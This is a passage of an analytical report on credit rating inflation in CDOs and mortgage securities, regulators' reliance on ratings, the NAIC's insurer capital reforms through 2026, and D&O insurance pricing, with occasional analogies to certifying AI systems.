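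Fitch's ten investment grades, from AAA to BBB−, covered historical default rates between 0.02% and 0.75% a year, so an agency had to estimate tiny probabilities very precisely to choose the right grade.

Many of the mortgage securities inside CDOs were already tranches of other pools, so these CDOs were in effect CDO-squareds. Coval and colleagues cite Moody's figures showing that CDOs with other structured securities as collateral grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Lending to subprime borrowers, whose credit is weak, had become common only recently, so there was little history from which to estimate default rates or correlations. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

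These simulations show how large errors could arise without dishonesty. But their parameter values only resemble those of real deals, and the simulations cannot show what the agencies believed.

### AAA tranches on junk-rated loans

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, collected data by hand on 531 CDOs that S&P rated between 2000 and the third quarter of 2007. The CDOs were backed by corporate loans, mostly to heavily indebted companies. The loans had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade, yet 70.7% of the value of the securities sold against them was rated AAA. All but one of the deals had a AAA tranche.

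S&P used the past default rates of similar debts to simulate how much of a pool might default. To get its rating, a tranche had to keep paying even if defaults reached a level that was very unlikely in the simulation. For a typical AAA tranche that level was 41% of the pool, and the simulated chance of exceeding it over seven years was at most 0.14%. For AA the level was 37%, and for BBB 26%. The December 2005 version of the model assumed a correlation of 0.15 between companies in the same sector and 0.05 between companies in different sectors.

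S&P gave this software to the banks that designed the deals. It calculated what share of the collateral they could remove and still get the grade they wanted. Benmelech and Dlugosz think this helps explain why the deals looked so alike, with 63% of them using one of four combinations of grades. An AI certifier that publishes its test would give developers a similar chance to do just enough to pass, but it would also let outsiders judge whether the test is any good.

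Pooling is supposed to produce AAA tranches from B+ loans, and these deals held up fairly well. At the end of 2008, after a severe year for credit, defaulted assets made up less than 3% of the portfolios of S&P's loan-backed CDOs from every year between 2003 and 2007. The AAA tranches could withstand defaults many times larger. By early 2009 most of the downgrades had been to mezzanine tranches, though Benmelech and Dlugosz thought senior ones might follow if the recession deepened.

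CDOs backed by mortgage securities were much less diverse. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined 534 CDOs that had bought asset-backed securities. On average, 70% of a CDO's holdings were mortgage or home equity securities, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that depended on housing. About three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. The borrowers had bought at similar prices under similar lending standards, so a fall in house prices would hurt most of them together. An investor could not tell from a AAA rating alone whether a CDO tranche depended on companies in thirty industries or on one housing market.

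The AAA share is also relevant to Partnoy's theory of the regulatory licence, which implies that demand should bunch at the lowest grade a rule accepts. The rule for American money market funds accepted AAA, AA+ and AA, but the 2010 paper notes that AA tranches were scarce, making up only 5% of the value of the loan-backed deals. Bank rules fit the theory better because, according to Coval and colleagues, a AAA security required half as much capital as other investment-grade debt. But in mid-2008 American banks did not yet have to follow Basel II, the newer version of those rules. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that investors may have treated AAA as riskless and everything else as risky, and that banks supplied what they wanted.

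### Grades above the agency's own model

To find rating inflation directly, a researcher needs to know what grade the agency would have given without it. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) comes close to this by using rating data from one of the three large agencies for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the share of each deal that the agency's own model would have allowed to be AAA.

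"Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?" (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares a rating agency's model for collateralized debt obligations with a simple simulation. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82, so the agency's model was fairly standard. But the model's results had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share of each deal that the agency actually rated AAA. The agency had adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

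The adjustments were largest where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of deals with the lowest modelled AAA share, the model gave 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest modelled share, the AAA share was 85.3% and the adjustment was almost zero. Deals of quite different quality ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

An agency might have good reasons to override its model, such as a manager's strong record or an insurer's guarantee on part of the deal. Griffin and Tang tested whether the manager's experience, insurance and other protections explained the adjustments, and found that they didn't. Deals with larger upward adjustments also suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009, which we wouldn't expect if the adjustments reflected good judgement about facts outside the model.

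Griffin and Tang also checked whether the agency applied its published limit on the default risk of a AAA tranche. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches from before April 2007 met it, and more than 90% met only the limit for AA. From about April 2007 new deals began to comply exactly, but the agency kept using the looser practice in its follow-up reports on older deals. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86bn less.

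The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), shows the same pattern of adjustments and later downgrades. It is the strongest evidence of rating inflation in this literature, though it covers only one agency and one product. It also measures performance by downgrades, which are the agency's own decisions. An agency under public attack in 2009 might have first downgraded the securities it had rated most generously, regardless of their eventual losses.

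### Ratings in the mortgage boom

Many of these CDOs hold mortgage-backed securities. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, studied deals from 2001 to 2007 backed by subprime loans and by Alt-A loans, whose borrowers have better credit scores but often incomplete paperwork. They found that the ratings were informative, since riskier pools of mortgages got fewer high ratings. But after they adjusted for the risk of the loans, rating standards declined progressively from the start of 2005 to mid-2007, the peak of the market. This fits the models in which ratings are least accurate in booms.

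Ashcraft and colleagues also tested whether the agencies had used the information available to them. They used a simple model, based only on facts known when a deal was sold, to identify deals with riskier mortgages. Among deals with the same initial ratings, the riskier ones later had more defaults, larger losses and larger downgrades. So did deals with many low-documentation loans, which lenders made without fully verifying the borrower's income. They found this throughout the period, including in deals from before the boom. An investor with the loan data could therefore have improved on the rating with fairly simple statistics.

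The effect of competition is harder to establish. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the growth of Fitch to study it, as the market went from being dominated by Moody's and S&P to having three large agencies. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to market yields and predicted default less well. Bolton and colleagues' model of shopping predicts this, but the evidence comes from ordinary corporate bonds, not structured products.

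Fitch didn't gain customers at random, so it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. That would make competition appear to have caused the rise. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but controlled for unobserved differences between industries. They found no significant relation between that share and the other agencies' ratings. The evidence that standards fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition lowered them.

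Another expected sign of ratings shopping is a tranche with only one rating and a poor later record. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in the 2010 paper that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, especially if the rating came from S&P. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping for a single favourable rating can explain only a limited part of the collapse.

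He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Predicting MBS Losses with Initial Yields*, measured performance by losses on mortgage securities instead of downgrades and also found that single-rated tranches did worse, though only below AAA. Among AAA tranches, 93% had two or three AAA ratings, and the agencies agreed 97% of the time. He, Qian and Strahan think that investors would not buy a tranche without several AAA ratings and that the agencies met that demand.

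Agreement among rating agencies should reassure an investor only if the agencies could have disagreed. Coval and colleagues note that all three agencies' CDO software used versions of the same statistical model, so an error in one was likely to be in the others. An issuer could also drop an agency that wouldn't give a AAA, and that agency's lower rating would never have appeared in the data. Several certificates for an AI system would likewise do little to corroborate each other if the certifiers had all run the same tests.

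### How bad the AAA ratings were

Ospina and Uhlig, in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, dispute the view that bad ratings of mortgage securities were a major cause of the crisis. They examined what American residential mortgage securities without a government agency's guarantee paid. AAA securities, the bulk of the market, had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, and subprime AAA securities did particularly well. Most of the losses fell on a small share of securities. Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating of AAA securities modest. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), puts total losses across all grades at under $350bn, or about 6.5% of the market's value before the crisis.

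The 2.3% loss on AAA mortgage securities is small next to the fall in market prices during the panic, but large for AAA debt. In the Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues reproduce, 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, which implies an expected loss of about 0.1% if investors recover half their money. On the same assumption, the expected loss is about 1.9% for BBB bonds and 3.6% for BBB−, so the AAA mortgage securities lost roughly what a BBB bond would be expected to lose. These losses come from a single housing crash, however, and correctly rated AAA securities could do badly in a decade that included one.

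Ospina and Uhlig's results are compatible with Griffin and Tang's because the two pairs studied different securities, though both kinds were rated on the same scale. Most AAA mortgage securities were senior claims directly on a pool of loans, and in Coval and colleagues' simulation such claims keep nearly all their value even when default risk doubles. CDOs often held the lower tranches, where errors in estimating default risk had larger effects. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the asset-backed CDO tranches it had rated, and 14% of those that started as AAA. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 with AAA ratings, 27 fell to junk.

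### What investors paid

The studies discussed so far concern the agencies, while evidence on buyers comes mostly from yields, the annual return a security offers at its price. A buyer who thinks a AAA tranche is riskier than its grade implies will pay less for it, which raises its yield. If securities with higher yields later have larger losses than others of the same grade, at least some buyers knew something about the risk that the ratings didn't reflect.

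Adelino (2009) tested whether the initial yields on mortgage-backed securities predicted their later performance. Below AAA, tranches with higher initial yields did worse later, so investors had distinguished better tranches from worse ones within a grade. Among AAA tranches, which made up most of the market by value, initial yields did not predict performance, and buyers seem to have relied on the rating.

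He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, suspected that rating agencies favoured large issuers, who brought them the most business. During the boom years from 2004 to 2006, tranches from large issuers offered higher initial yields than similar tranches from small ones, both at AAA and below, and later fell further in price. Some buyers had therefore noticed the extra risk.

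The discount on large issuers' securities was small. According to HousingWire, a trade publication, the paper found that the yield spread, the extra yield over a safe benchmark, was about 10% higher for large issuers. If a small issuer's tranche paid 0.30 percentage points above the benchmark, a large issuer's would have paid about 0.33, or $30,000 more a year on a $100m holding. The later fall in prices doesn't prove that this was too little, since riskier securities should fall further in a crash. But the extra yield was tiny compared with the losses on many boom-year deals.

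Other evidence, though preliminary, suggests that buyers gave ratings too much weight. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) compared subprime securities with similar loans and structure but different ratings. Ratings were closely related to prices, but the rating differences between similar securities were much weaker predictors of default.

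Coval and colleagues argue that senior CDO tranches would have been mispriced even if every AAA rating had been accurate, because a rating doesn't indicate the economic conditions in which losses are likely. These tranches were likely to fail mainly in a severe recession, when investors could least afford the losses, so they should have paid more than corporate bonds of the same grade. By the study's calculations, the extra yield was far too small.

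Having a great deal of money at stake did not protect the buyers of asset-backed CDOs, or make the insurers that had to cover losses careful enough. The 2010 paper lists write-downs on these securities of $34.1bn at Citigroup and $26.1bn at Merrill Lynch, both of which had helped to create such securities, and $33.2bn at the insurer AIG. Ambac and MBIA, which specialised in guaranteeing bonds, had insured all 534 of the CDOs in the paper's collateral data, and wrote down $11.1bn and $3.5bn.

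### Whether ratings reduced checking

None of these results shows that a rating caused an investor to check less. The lack of information in AAA yields could mean that buyers stopped checking the loans because they had a rating, but it also fits buyers who would never have checked because they had no loan data or staff to analyse it. Other investors may have checked, disliked what they found and bought nothing, which the yields would not show because they reflect only the prices that buyers paid.

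The later paper by He and colleagues comes closest to the question. Below AAA, initial yields predicted losses for tranches with one rating but not for tranches with several. Crowding out would produce this pattern if buyers did their own analysis when a tranche had one rating and did less when it had two or three. But several honest raters may also have left less for buyers to discover. The ratings did explain more about the multi-rated tranches, which favours this second explanation. Issuers also chose how many ratings to publish, so the two groups differed in other ways.

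Benmelech and Dlugosz cite a survey of 200 pension plan sponsors and investment managers in the United States and Europe, 75% of whom had a minimum rating for the bonds they bought. A fund can use a minimum rating in place of its own analysis or to narrow the list of bonds before its analysts start work, and the survey answers don't show which the respondents did.

Investors could sometimes check the assumptions behind a rating with little effort. Coval and colleagues quote Robert Rodriguez, the chief executive of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, describing a conference call with Fitch in March 2007. His colleague asked what drove the rating model, and Fitch's staff replied that it assumed house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage. If prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, they said, the models would break down completely, and the damage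 might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Rodriguez described the call in a speech that June, before most of the downgrades.

To measure how many other buyers would have investigated a security's safety if it had not been rated, a researcher would need similar rated and unrated securities and a record of the work buyers did on each. Structured finance offers almost no such comparison. Issuers sought ratings from the beginning so that funds restricted to rated debt could buy. The main unrated pieces were the bottom layers, which made up about 11% of the value of the loan-backed deals. These layers are paid last and attract a different kind of buyer.

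## Official records of how regulators came to rely on ratings

Regulators wrote many of the rules that led funds and banks to seek rated debt. They began using private ratings in the 1930s, and by 2008 ratings helped determine how much capital American banks, brokers and insurers had to hold and what money market funds could buy. In each case a regulator needed to sort a large number of bonds by risk, and the rating agencies had already done so.

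### How ratings entered the rules

The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises America's national banks, began using ratings in 1931, as bond prices collapsed. Banks could keep bonds rated BBB or better on their books at cost, but had to write lower-rated ones down towards market value. In 1936 the federal bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and told them to identify these from the rating agencies' published manuals. Investors paid for the manuals, and issuers began paying for ratings only around 1970, so the early rules relied on agencies paid by the investors they were warning.

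The SEC's net capital rule requires securities firms to hold capital against falls in the value of their assets, and in 1975 the SEC began requiring less for highly rated debt. To stop firms from relying on new agencies that would rate anything AAA, it accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs). The SEC did not define the term, and its staff decided who qualified. They first recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch, then only four more firms over the next 25 years. Mergers had reduced the total to three by the end of 2000. In 1991 the SEC also used NRSRO ratings to regulate money market funds, which could keep no more than 5% of their assets in short-term debt that lacked a top-tier rating.

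Bank capital rules gave the clearest reward for a high rating. In 2001, federal bank regulators issued a rule that set each tranche's risk weight according to its rating, and a bank had to hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount.

| $100m of | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home loans, held directly | 50% | $4m |
| Securities rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6m |
| Securities rated A | 50% | $4m |
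| Securities rated BBB | 100% | $8m |
| Securities rated BB | 200% | $16m |

A bank with $100m of home loans therefore needed $4m of capital. If it sold the loans to a trust and bought back $90m of AAA tranches, it needed only $1.44m. The lower requirement was reasonable if the rating was right, since whoever held the other $10m would absorb the first losses. If the rating was wrong, the bank still owned most of a bad pool of loans, with little more than a third of the original capital.

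The 2004 Basel II accord, an agreement among bank supervisors from the main financial centres, set a similar scale, with a 20% risk weight for both AAA and AA tranches and 350% for BB. Large American banks had not yet adopted it when the crisis began, but the 2001 rule already let them hold less capital against highly rated tranches. Neither scale explains why banks created so few AA tranches, because both gave AA the same weight as AAA.

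None of these rules gave regulators a way to test a rating. In 2006 Congress passed a law that let the SEC register and inspect rating agencies but barred it from regulating their methods. The SEC could check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but it could not order the agency to change bad ones.

### What the inquiries found

Three official inquiries obtained the agencies' internal records after the crisis, and two of them also questioned witnesses. Messages written before the collapse are better evidence of what people knew than testimony from witnesses who had since lost money, jobs or reputations.

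SEC staff examined Fitch, Moody's and S&P and published a summary of their findings in July 2008. None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. They also did not verify the loan data that issuers supplied. The law did not require them to, and they told investors that they did not. One agency regularly assumed smaller losses on subprime second mortgages than its own model predicted, without recording why. The staff also found an instant message from April 2007 in which an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half the risk of a deal, and joked that the firm would rate a deal even if cows had structured it.

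A joke doesn't prove that anyone issued a rating they believed was false. The unexplained departures from the model are more serious because Griffin and Tang, as outside researchers, found similar ones when they compared CDO ratings with an agency's own calculations.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report in April 2011, along with many internal emails. In a 2004 email, an S&P employee wrote about meeting to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs of real-estate assets because S&P risked losing deals. The email is direct evidence that commercial pressure affected discussions of standards, which statistical studies can only infer. The subcommittee also found that Moody's and S&P tightened their mortgage models in 2006 but did not apply the new versions to securities they had already rated. Investors who held those securities were relying on grades that the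 agencies would no longer have given to new ones.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, reported in January 2011. Former Moody's employees told it that the pursuit of market share had weakened their ability to refuse a deal. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said that the agency was not satisfied with how its housing ratings had performed, but he attributed their performance to a downturn of unprecedented severity. Both sides had reasons to remember events as they did, but the emails support the former employees more than McDaniel, at least on whether the pressure existed.

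The commission's account of buyers relied heavily on what executives said afterwards. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup until late 2007, said it would not have been useful for anyone to warn him of a one-in-a-billion chance that $40bn of AAA assets would lose value. If he was right about his own thinking, the rating determined which risks reached him. But blaming the rating also suits an executive whose bank lost tens of billions. Citigroup had also created many such securities itself, so it had access to information that an ordinary buyer lacked.

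Six of the ten commissioners concluded that investors relied on the agencies, "often blindly", and that rules required some of them to do so. Henry Paulson, the former Treasury secretary, criticised regulators in his testimony for the same reliance. The capital rules themselves show that regulators let the agencies decide how risky a tranche was.

In a March 2008 report, the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank and securities supervisors from five countries, compared large financial firms. Firms that had avoided the worst losses had tended to build their own expertise in valuing complex securities and did not rely on ratings alone. Some of the firms with the heaviest losses had relied on the ratings. The comparison covers few firms, and the cautious ones may have done better for other reasons, such as owning less of the bad debt. But it suggests that buyers could have checked the securities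 independently, and that some firms with the money to do so chose not to.

### Removing ratings from federal rules

Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of financial regulation after the crisis. The section required each federal agency to find, within a year, every rule that required the use of credit ratings, and to replace the ratings with its own standard of creditworthiness. The work took longer. The Comptroller rewrote the bank investment rules in 2012 to make banks judge for themselves whether an issuer can meet its commitments. The SEC removed ratings from the net capital rule at the end of 2013 and from the money market fund rule in 2015.

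Bank regulators still needed a way to set capital for tranches, and in 2013 they chose a formula. Its main inputs are the capital charge on the underlying loans, the share of losses that the junior tranches absorb and the share of loans in serious arrears. For example, a bank might hold a $100m senior tranche that loses money only after the junior claims have absorbed losses of 10% of a pool of ordinary home loans. While all the borrowers pay on time, the bank needs $1.6m of capital, which is the minimum and the same amount that a AAA tranche required before. If a fifth of the borrowers fall 90 days behind, the requirement rises to about $12m, even if no agency has downgraded the tranche.

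The formula can't be swayed by flattery, but it leaves out much of what a good analyst would notice. Under the formula, a new pool of loans to borrowers who lied about their income looks safe until they stop paying. An honest rating could show a bank the risk in advance.

Section 939A is a poor natural experiment. The agencies changed their rules at different times, alongside much stricter capital requirements, and each change applied to all the regulated firms at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. The section also left private investors free to set minimum ratings in their own guidelines, and it applied only to federal agencies, while the states regulate insurance in the United States.

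### Insurers after the switch in 2009

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state insurance regulators, provides a better experiment because it stopped using ratings for only one kind of security. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) describes the change and traces what insurers did until 2015.

Since 1994 the NAIC has set capital requirements by sorting bonds into six risk classes. A security's credit rating used to determine its class. For every $100 of bonds, a life insurer needed 40 cents of capital if they were rated AA, $1.30 if BBB and $10 if B. After the agencies' mass downgrades, this rule would have quadrupled the capital required for mortgage securities between 2008 and 2009, when insurers were losing money and would have struggled to raise more capital.

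The NAIC instead bought estimates of expected losses from two large investment managers. PIMCO assessed securities backed by home loans from the end of 2009, and BlackRock assessed those backed by commercial mortgages from the end of 2010. The official reason for the change was that ratings had proved flawed. The regulator now chose and paid the assessor, so issuers could no longer shop for a more favorable assessment. Both firms also invest in bonds, but Becker and colleagues looked for signs that the firms' own holdings or trading had affected their estimates and found nothing unusual.

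The way the NAIC turned those estimates into capital requirements mattered more. The requirement is roughly the expected loss minus the amount by which the insurer has already written the security down. Suppose an insurer owns a mortgage security with a face value of $100, which it has written down to $90, and PIMCO expects a loss of $12. The difference is $2, or 2.2% of the book value. The NAIC sets the charge in steps, and 2.2% falls in the second class, which has a charge of 1.3%, so the insurer needs about $1.17 of capital. If the agencies had rated the security B, the old rule would have required $9.

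An insurer needs capital mainly for losses larger than it expects. If the security in this example eventually loses $20, the insurer has already absorbed $10 through the write-down, and its capital covers $1.17 of the other $10, compared with $9 under the old rule. Becker and colleagues argue that the reform in effect eliminated capital requirements for these securities, because the write-down was usually about as large as the expected loss. Like a rating, the new estimate did not account for whether losses would come in a severe recession.

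The estimates were also somewhat generous. On average, they implied that a security was worth 86% of its face value, when its market price was 81%. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap to the method, which made losses look smaller than they were by ignoring lost interest payments and using too high a discount rate for losses concentrated in bad times.

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculate that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73bn of capital for their mortgage securities, compared with $19.36bn if the old system had continued. Becker and colleagues estimate that by 2015 the new rule had cut the requirement by about 92%. By then insurers needed less capital per dollar of mortgage securities than per dollar of other bonds, though the mortgage securities had much worse ratings.

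### What insurers kept and bought

Between 2005 and 2008, an average of 2.6% of insurers' mortgage securities had ratings below investment grade. Downgrades raised the share to 22% in 2009, and it rose further to 34% in 2015. The share stayed close to 5% throughout in the rest of their bond portfolios, because insurers sold bonds after downgrades and bought highly rated ones. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of insurers' low-grade bonds.

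Most of this came from insurers not selling. Before the reform, insurers were more likely to sell a security, mortgage or otherwise, after a downgrade that raised their capital charge. After the reform, they still reacted this way to downgrades of other bonds, but much less to downgrades of mortgage securities. When a mortgage security fell from the lowest investment-grade class to the one below, insurers were 2.2 percentage points less likely to sell it than they would have been under the old system, a drop equal to about a sixth of the usual rate of selling.

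Insurers kept downgraded mortgage securities largely because the capital charges on them had disappeared. Becker and colleagues used the steps in the new rule to test whether insurers had instead kept them in the hope that prices would recover. A life insurer pays a charge of 1.3% on a security just below the 2.95% step and 4.6% on one just above it, though the two securities are almost equally risky. In their basic estimate, crossing that step made a life insurer 3.4 percentage points more likely to sell, and crossing the next made it 5.7 points more likely. Life insurers therefore still responded to capital charges after the reform. Property and casualty insurers, whose capital depends more on the policies they write than on their investments, hardly responded.

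Insurers also bought more of the mortgage securities that the rule favoured. Their share of new mortgage securities rose by 4.2 percentage points after the reform, or 2.4 points if very small issues are excluded. The increase was 4.6 points larger for securities below investment grade than for other mortgage securities, which is large given that insurers held 4.7% of the average new security. Life insurers accounted for all of the increase. But banks issued few mortgage securities after the crisis, so these purchases added little to the industry's total risk.

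In an interview in Retirement Income Journal's *Private Equity's Annuity Edge*, Natasha Sarin described private equity firms that acquired life insurers between 2009 and 2014 and immediately bought large amounts of mortgage securities at depressed prices. The rule made these purchases attractive because an insurer that pays $70 for a security with an expected loss of $30 needs almost no capital for it.

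The published version of the study, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), adds that financially constrained insurers, whose policyholders most need a cushion against losses, were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities. Hanley and Nikolova (2013), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, also found that insurers became less likely to sell mortgage securities.

This experiment shows that insurers respond to the reward attached to a grade, which supports Partnoy's argument about regulatory licences. It is weaker evidence on the effects of replacing ratings, because the NAIC changed the source of the estimates and cut the capital requirement at the same time. A regulator could have bought the same estimates and required an adequate capital buffer on top. The study also does not measure whether insurers analysed their securities more carefully once the grade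 no longer affected their capital requirements.

Becker and colleagues offer two explanations for the generosity. Regulators may have wanted to prevent insurers from all selling at once in a panic, but relief for securities that insurers already owned would have been enough for that, and the NAIC permanently extended it to new purchases. Or the industry may have influenced its regulators. Companies that gained from the reform were larger and more indebted, and 40% of them were life insurers, compared with 17.8% of those that did not gain. Becker and colleagues don't claim that this proves lobbying. For AI, the case suggests that a regulator who stops accepting a private certificate could still end up with a weaker rule if the companies that preferred the certificate help write its replacement.

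### The grades that never left

The NAIC continued to use ratings for nearly everything else. *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the system, which dates from 2004 and saves the NAIC's analysts from assessing every bond an insurer owns. The NAIC recognises every NRSRO, and a security rated by one usually receives the matching official risk grade automatically. In 2024, 14 years after Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings, more than 152,000 securities got their official grades this way.

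Many insurers have since bought loans that do not trade publicly. Some of these loans have private letter ratings, which an agency gives only to the issuer and certain investors, so other investors can't see or criticise them. JD Supra's *Private Credit Fund Investments* reports that NAIC staff were concerned about these ratings, and that insurers could face higher capital charges if the NAIC judged a rating unreasonable. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes* (2026) reports that the NAIC adopted amendments in November 2024 that gave its investment staff more discretion. Private Debt Investor's *NAIC eyes new framework for regulatory credit ratings* reported that, from 1 January 2026, state regulators would have more leeway to challenge ratings.

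Challenging one rating at a time doesn't show whether an agency is reliable, so the NAIC also worked on a framework for checking the agencies. In June 2025 it hired the accounting firm PwC to help, and in May 2026 it published a draft. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that insurers, agencies and trade groups sent in about 90 pages of objections. One objection was that the NAIC would become a regulator of rating agencies, a role that federal law reserves to the SEC. Jake Garn, the Utah official who chaired the working group, replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to do their analysis and only wanted to be a more responsible and better-informed user of their ratings.

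According to Mayer Brown's summary of the revised October draft, regulators would start with the ratings that matter most to insurers' balance sheets and compare them with historical data. If the comparison raises doubts, they could question the rating agency about its methods and review individual ratings. Remedies would start with a watchlist or more testing. An annual report would summarise the findings, and the NAIC would explain its analysis without promising to publish every formula.

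The draft would also provisionally accept the current agencies for 36 months while regulators learned how to assess them, and the working group could extend this period. To qualify, an agency would have to keep meeting the existing criteria, agree to supply data, and have no materially adverse findings in its latest SEC examination.

The NAIC's Financial Condition Committee adopted the framework on 17 November 2026, according to *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), a summary by the law firm Dechert. The committee gave no date for putting it into effect. If the framework works, the regulator that uses the grades will regularly examine them, which the rules of 1936, 1975 and 2001 did not provide for. An AI regulator that accepted certificates could examine them regularly from the start, but it would need the certifiers' test results and staff able to judge them.

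In the same autumn the NAIC stepped back from replacing ratings for collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), the loan-backed CDOs that had held up fairly well in 2008. It had planned to have its own staff model them. In October a working group dropped mandatory modelling, and the Invested Assets Task Force adopted the group's report at the November meeting. CLO ratings can again determine official grades automatically, though the NAIC may still model CLOs that don't qualify for this.

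The grade also matters much more now. In August the NAIC adopted new capital charges for CLOs held by life insurers, effective from the end of 2026. The figures below are from Mayer Brown's *The NAIC RBC Investment Risk And Analysis (E) Working Group* (2026), converted into the pre-tax capital needed for a $100m holding.

| Rating | Old charge | New charge |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.16m | $0.04m |
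| A | $0.82m | $0.17m |
| BBB | $1.52m | $3.25m |
| BBB− | $2.17m | $3.28m |
| BB+ | $3.15m | $15.13m |
| BB | $4.54m | $25.16m |

A BBB− rating instead of BB+ saved a life insurer about $1m of capital under the old charges and saves almost $12m under the new ones. The steeper scale reflects the risk of lower tranches better, but it also makes the higher rating more valuable to insurers, and so to issuers who want to sell to them. In the model by Opp and colleagues, agencies stop gathering information if the regulatory benefit of a higher rating is large enough.

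The NAIC partly guarded against this with a charge that doesn't depend only on the rating. If a CLO tranche backed by widely syndicated loans is rated BBB− or lower and makes up 4% or less of the deal, the insurer must hold a further $11.8m per $100m. Such thin tranches are the most fragile, and anyone can work out a tranche's thickness from the latest report on the deal.

Insurance regulators are stricter about public use of their own numbers. They divide an insurer's capital by the amount its risks require and use the ratio to identify companies in trouble. Mayer Brown reports that an NAIC committee reaffirmed in July 2026 that the ratio is for finding weak insurers, not for ranking sound ones. State laws generally forbid insurers and their agents from using it to compare competitors, so a company can't advertise a high ratio as proof that it is safer than its rivals. Issuers faced no such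 prohibition on the AAA grade, which they used to sell securities to investors as well as to satisfy regulators.

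## What insurance prices reveal in older industries

Insurers have judged the safety of other businesses for well over a century. They have priced the risk of house fires, boiler explosions and car crashes, and more recently of shareholder lawsuits and computer break-ins. A premium can work as a public signal only if it varies with the policyholder's safety and outsiders can see it, and premiums in these lines seldom meet both conditions.

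### Lawsuits against company directors

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders, employees, regulators or competitors sue a company's managers. Badly governed companies, where shareholders have little control over managers, should attract more of these suits and so pay more for cover. In an April 2003 speech quoted by Insurance Journal (2003), SEC commissioner Cynthia Glassman said that companies without rigorous governance would pay a risk premium.

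Core tested the idea in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (2000), using data from Canada, where companies had to disclose whether they bought D&O cover and on what terms. He started with 246 companies and had usable premiums for 110 of them, for financial years ending between June 1993 and May 1994. He compared the premiums with nine measures of governance, after adjusting for size, profitability, past lawsuits, exposure to American courts and the chief executive's experience. Five of the nine were linked to premiums: companies paid more if insiders controlled more of the votes, insiders owned less of the shares by value, the board had fewer outside directors, the chief executive had appointed more of those outsiders, or top managers had employment contracts.

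Core estimated that a company with governance one standard deviation weaker than average paid about 32% more for insurance than a similar company. Part of the difference arose because weakly governed companies bought higher limits, but his figures imply that they still paid about 23% more for the same limit. He also found that their chief executives earned about 26% more than size and performance would explain. Companies whose premiums looked high for their business risk also tended to have this excess pay, which suggests that insurers had noticed something that harmed shareholders, not only a higher risk of nuisance suits.

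However, the evidence comes from one small sample. Core also chose the weights in his governance index to best fit the same premiums, which tends to exaggerate the index's effect. When he instead took the part of each premium that business risk and the limit could not explain, its correlation with the index was 0.34, so the two shared only about 12% of their variation. A shareholder judging a company's governance from its premium would have to adjust for everything else in the price, and would still have only a rough clue.

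Governance affects the price because the insurer can't easily avoid paying for bad governance. The policy excludes managers who act in bad faith, but only if they admit it or a court finds it, and most suits settle with no admission. Core points out that the premium would not need to reflect weak governance if insurers could exclude every claim that arose from it.

For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed 41 people in the American market, including 21 underwriters from 14 insurers, about how insurers set these prices. Underwriters start with a simple formula based on easily observed facts, such as the company's market value and the volatility of its share price. They then raise or lower the price at their discretion, in a way that even their employers' actuaries often can't see.

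Underwriters told Baker and Griffith that they looked beyond board structure to what they called culture and character. They asked how bad news reached senior managers, and whether bonuses gave sales staff a reason to ship goods early. One underwriter asked a finance chief whether his company had ever polluted an aquifer. The finance chief replied that it was a small aquifer, and the underwriter concluded that the man decided for himself which laws applied to him. Few outsiders get to ask such questions, and an applicant who hides relevant facts risks losing the cover, so the price could contain information that isn't available anywhere else.

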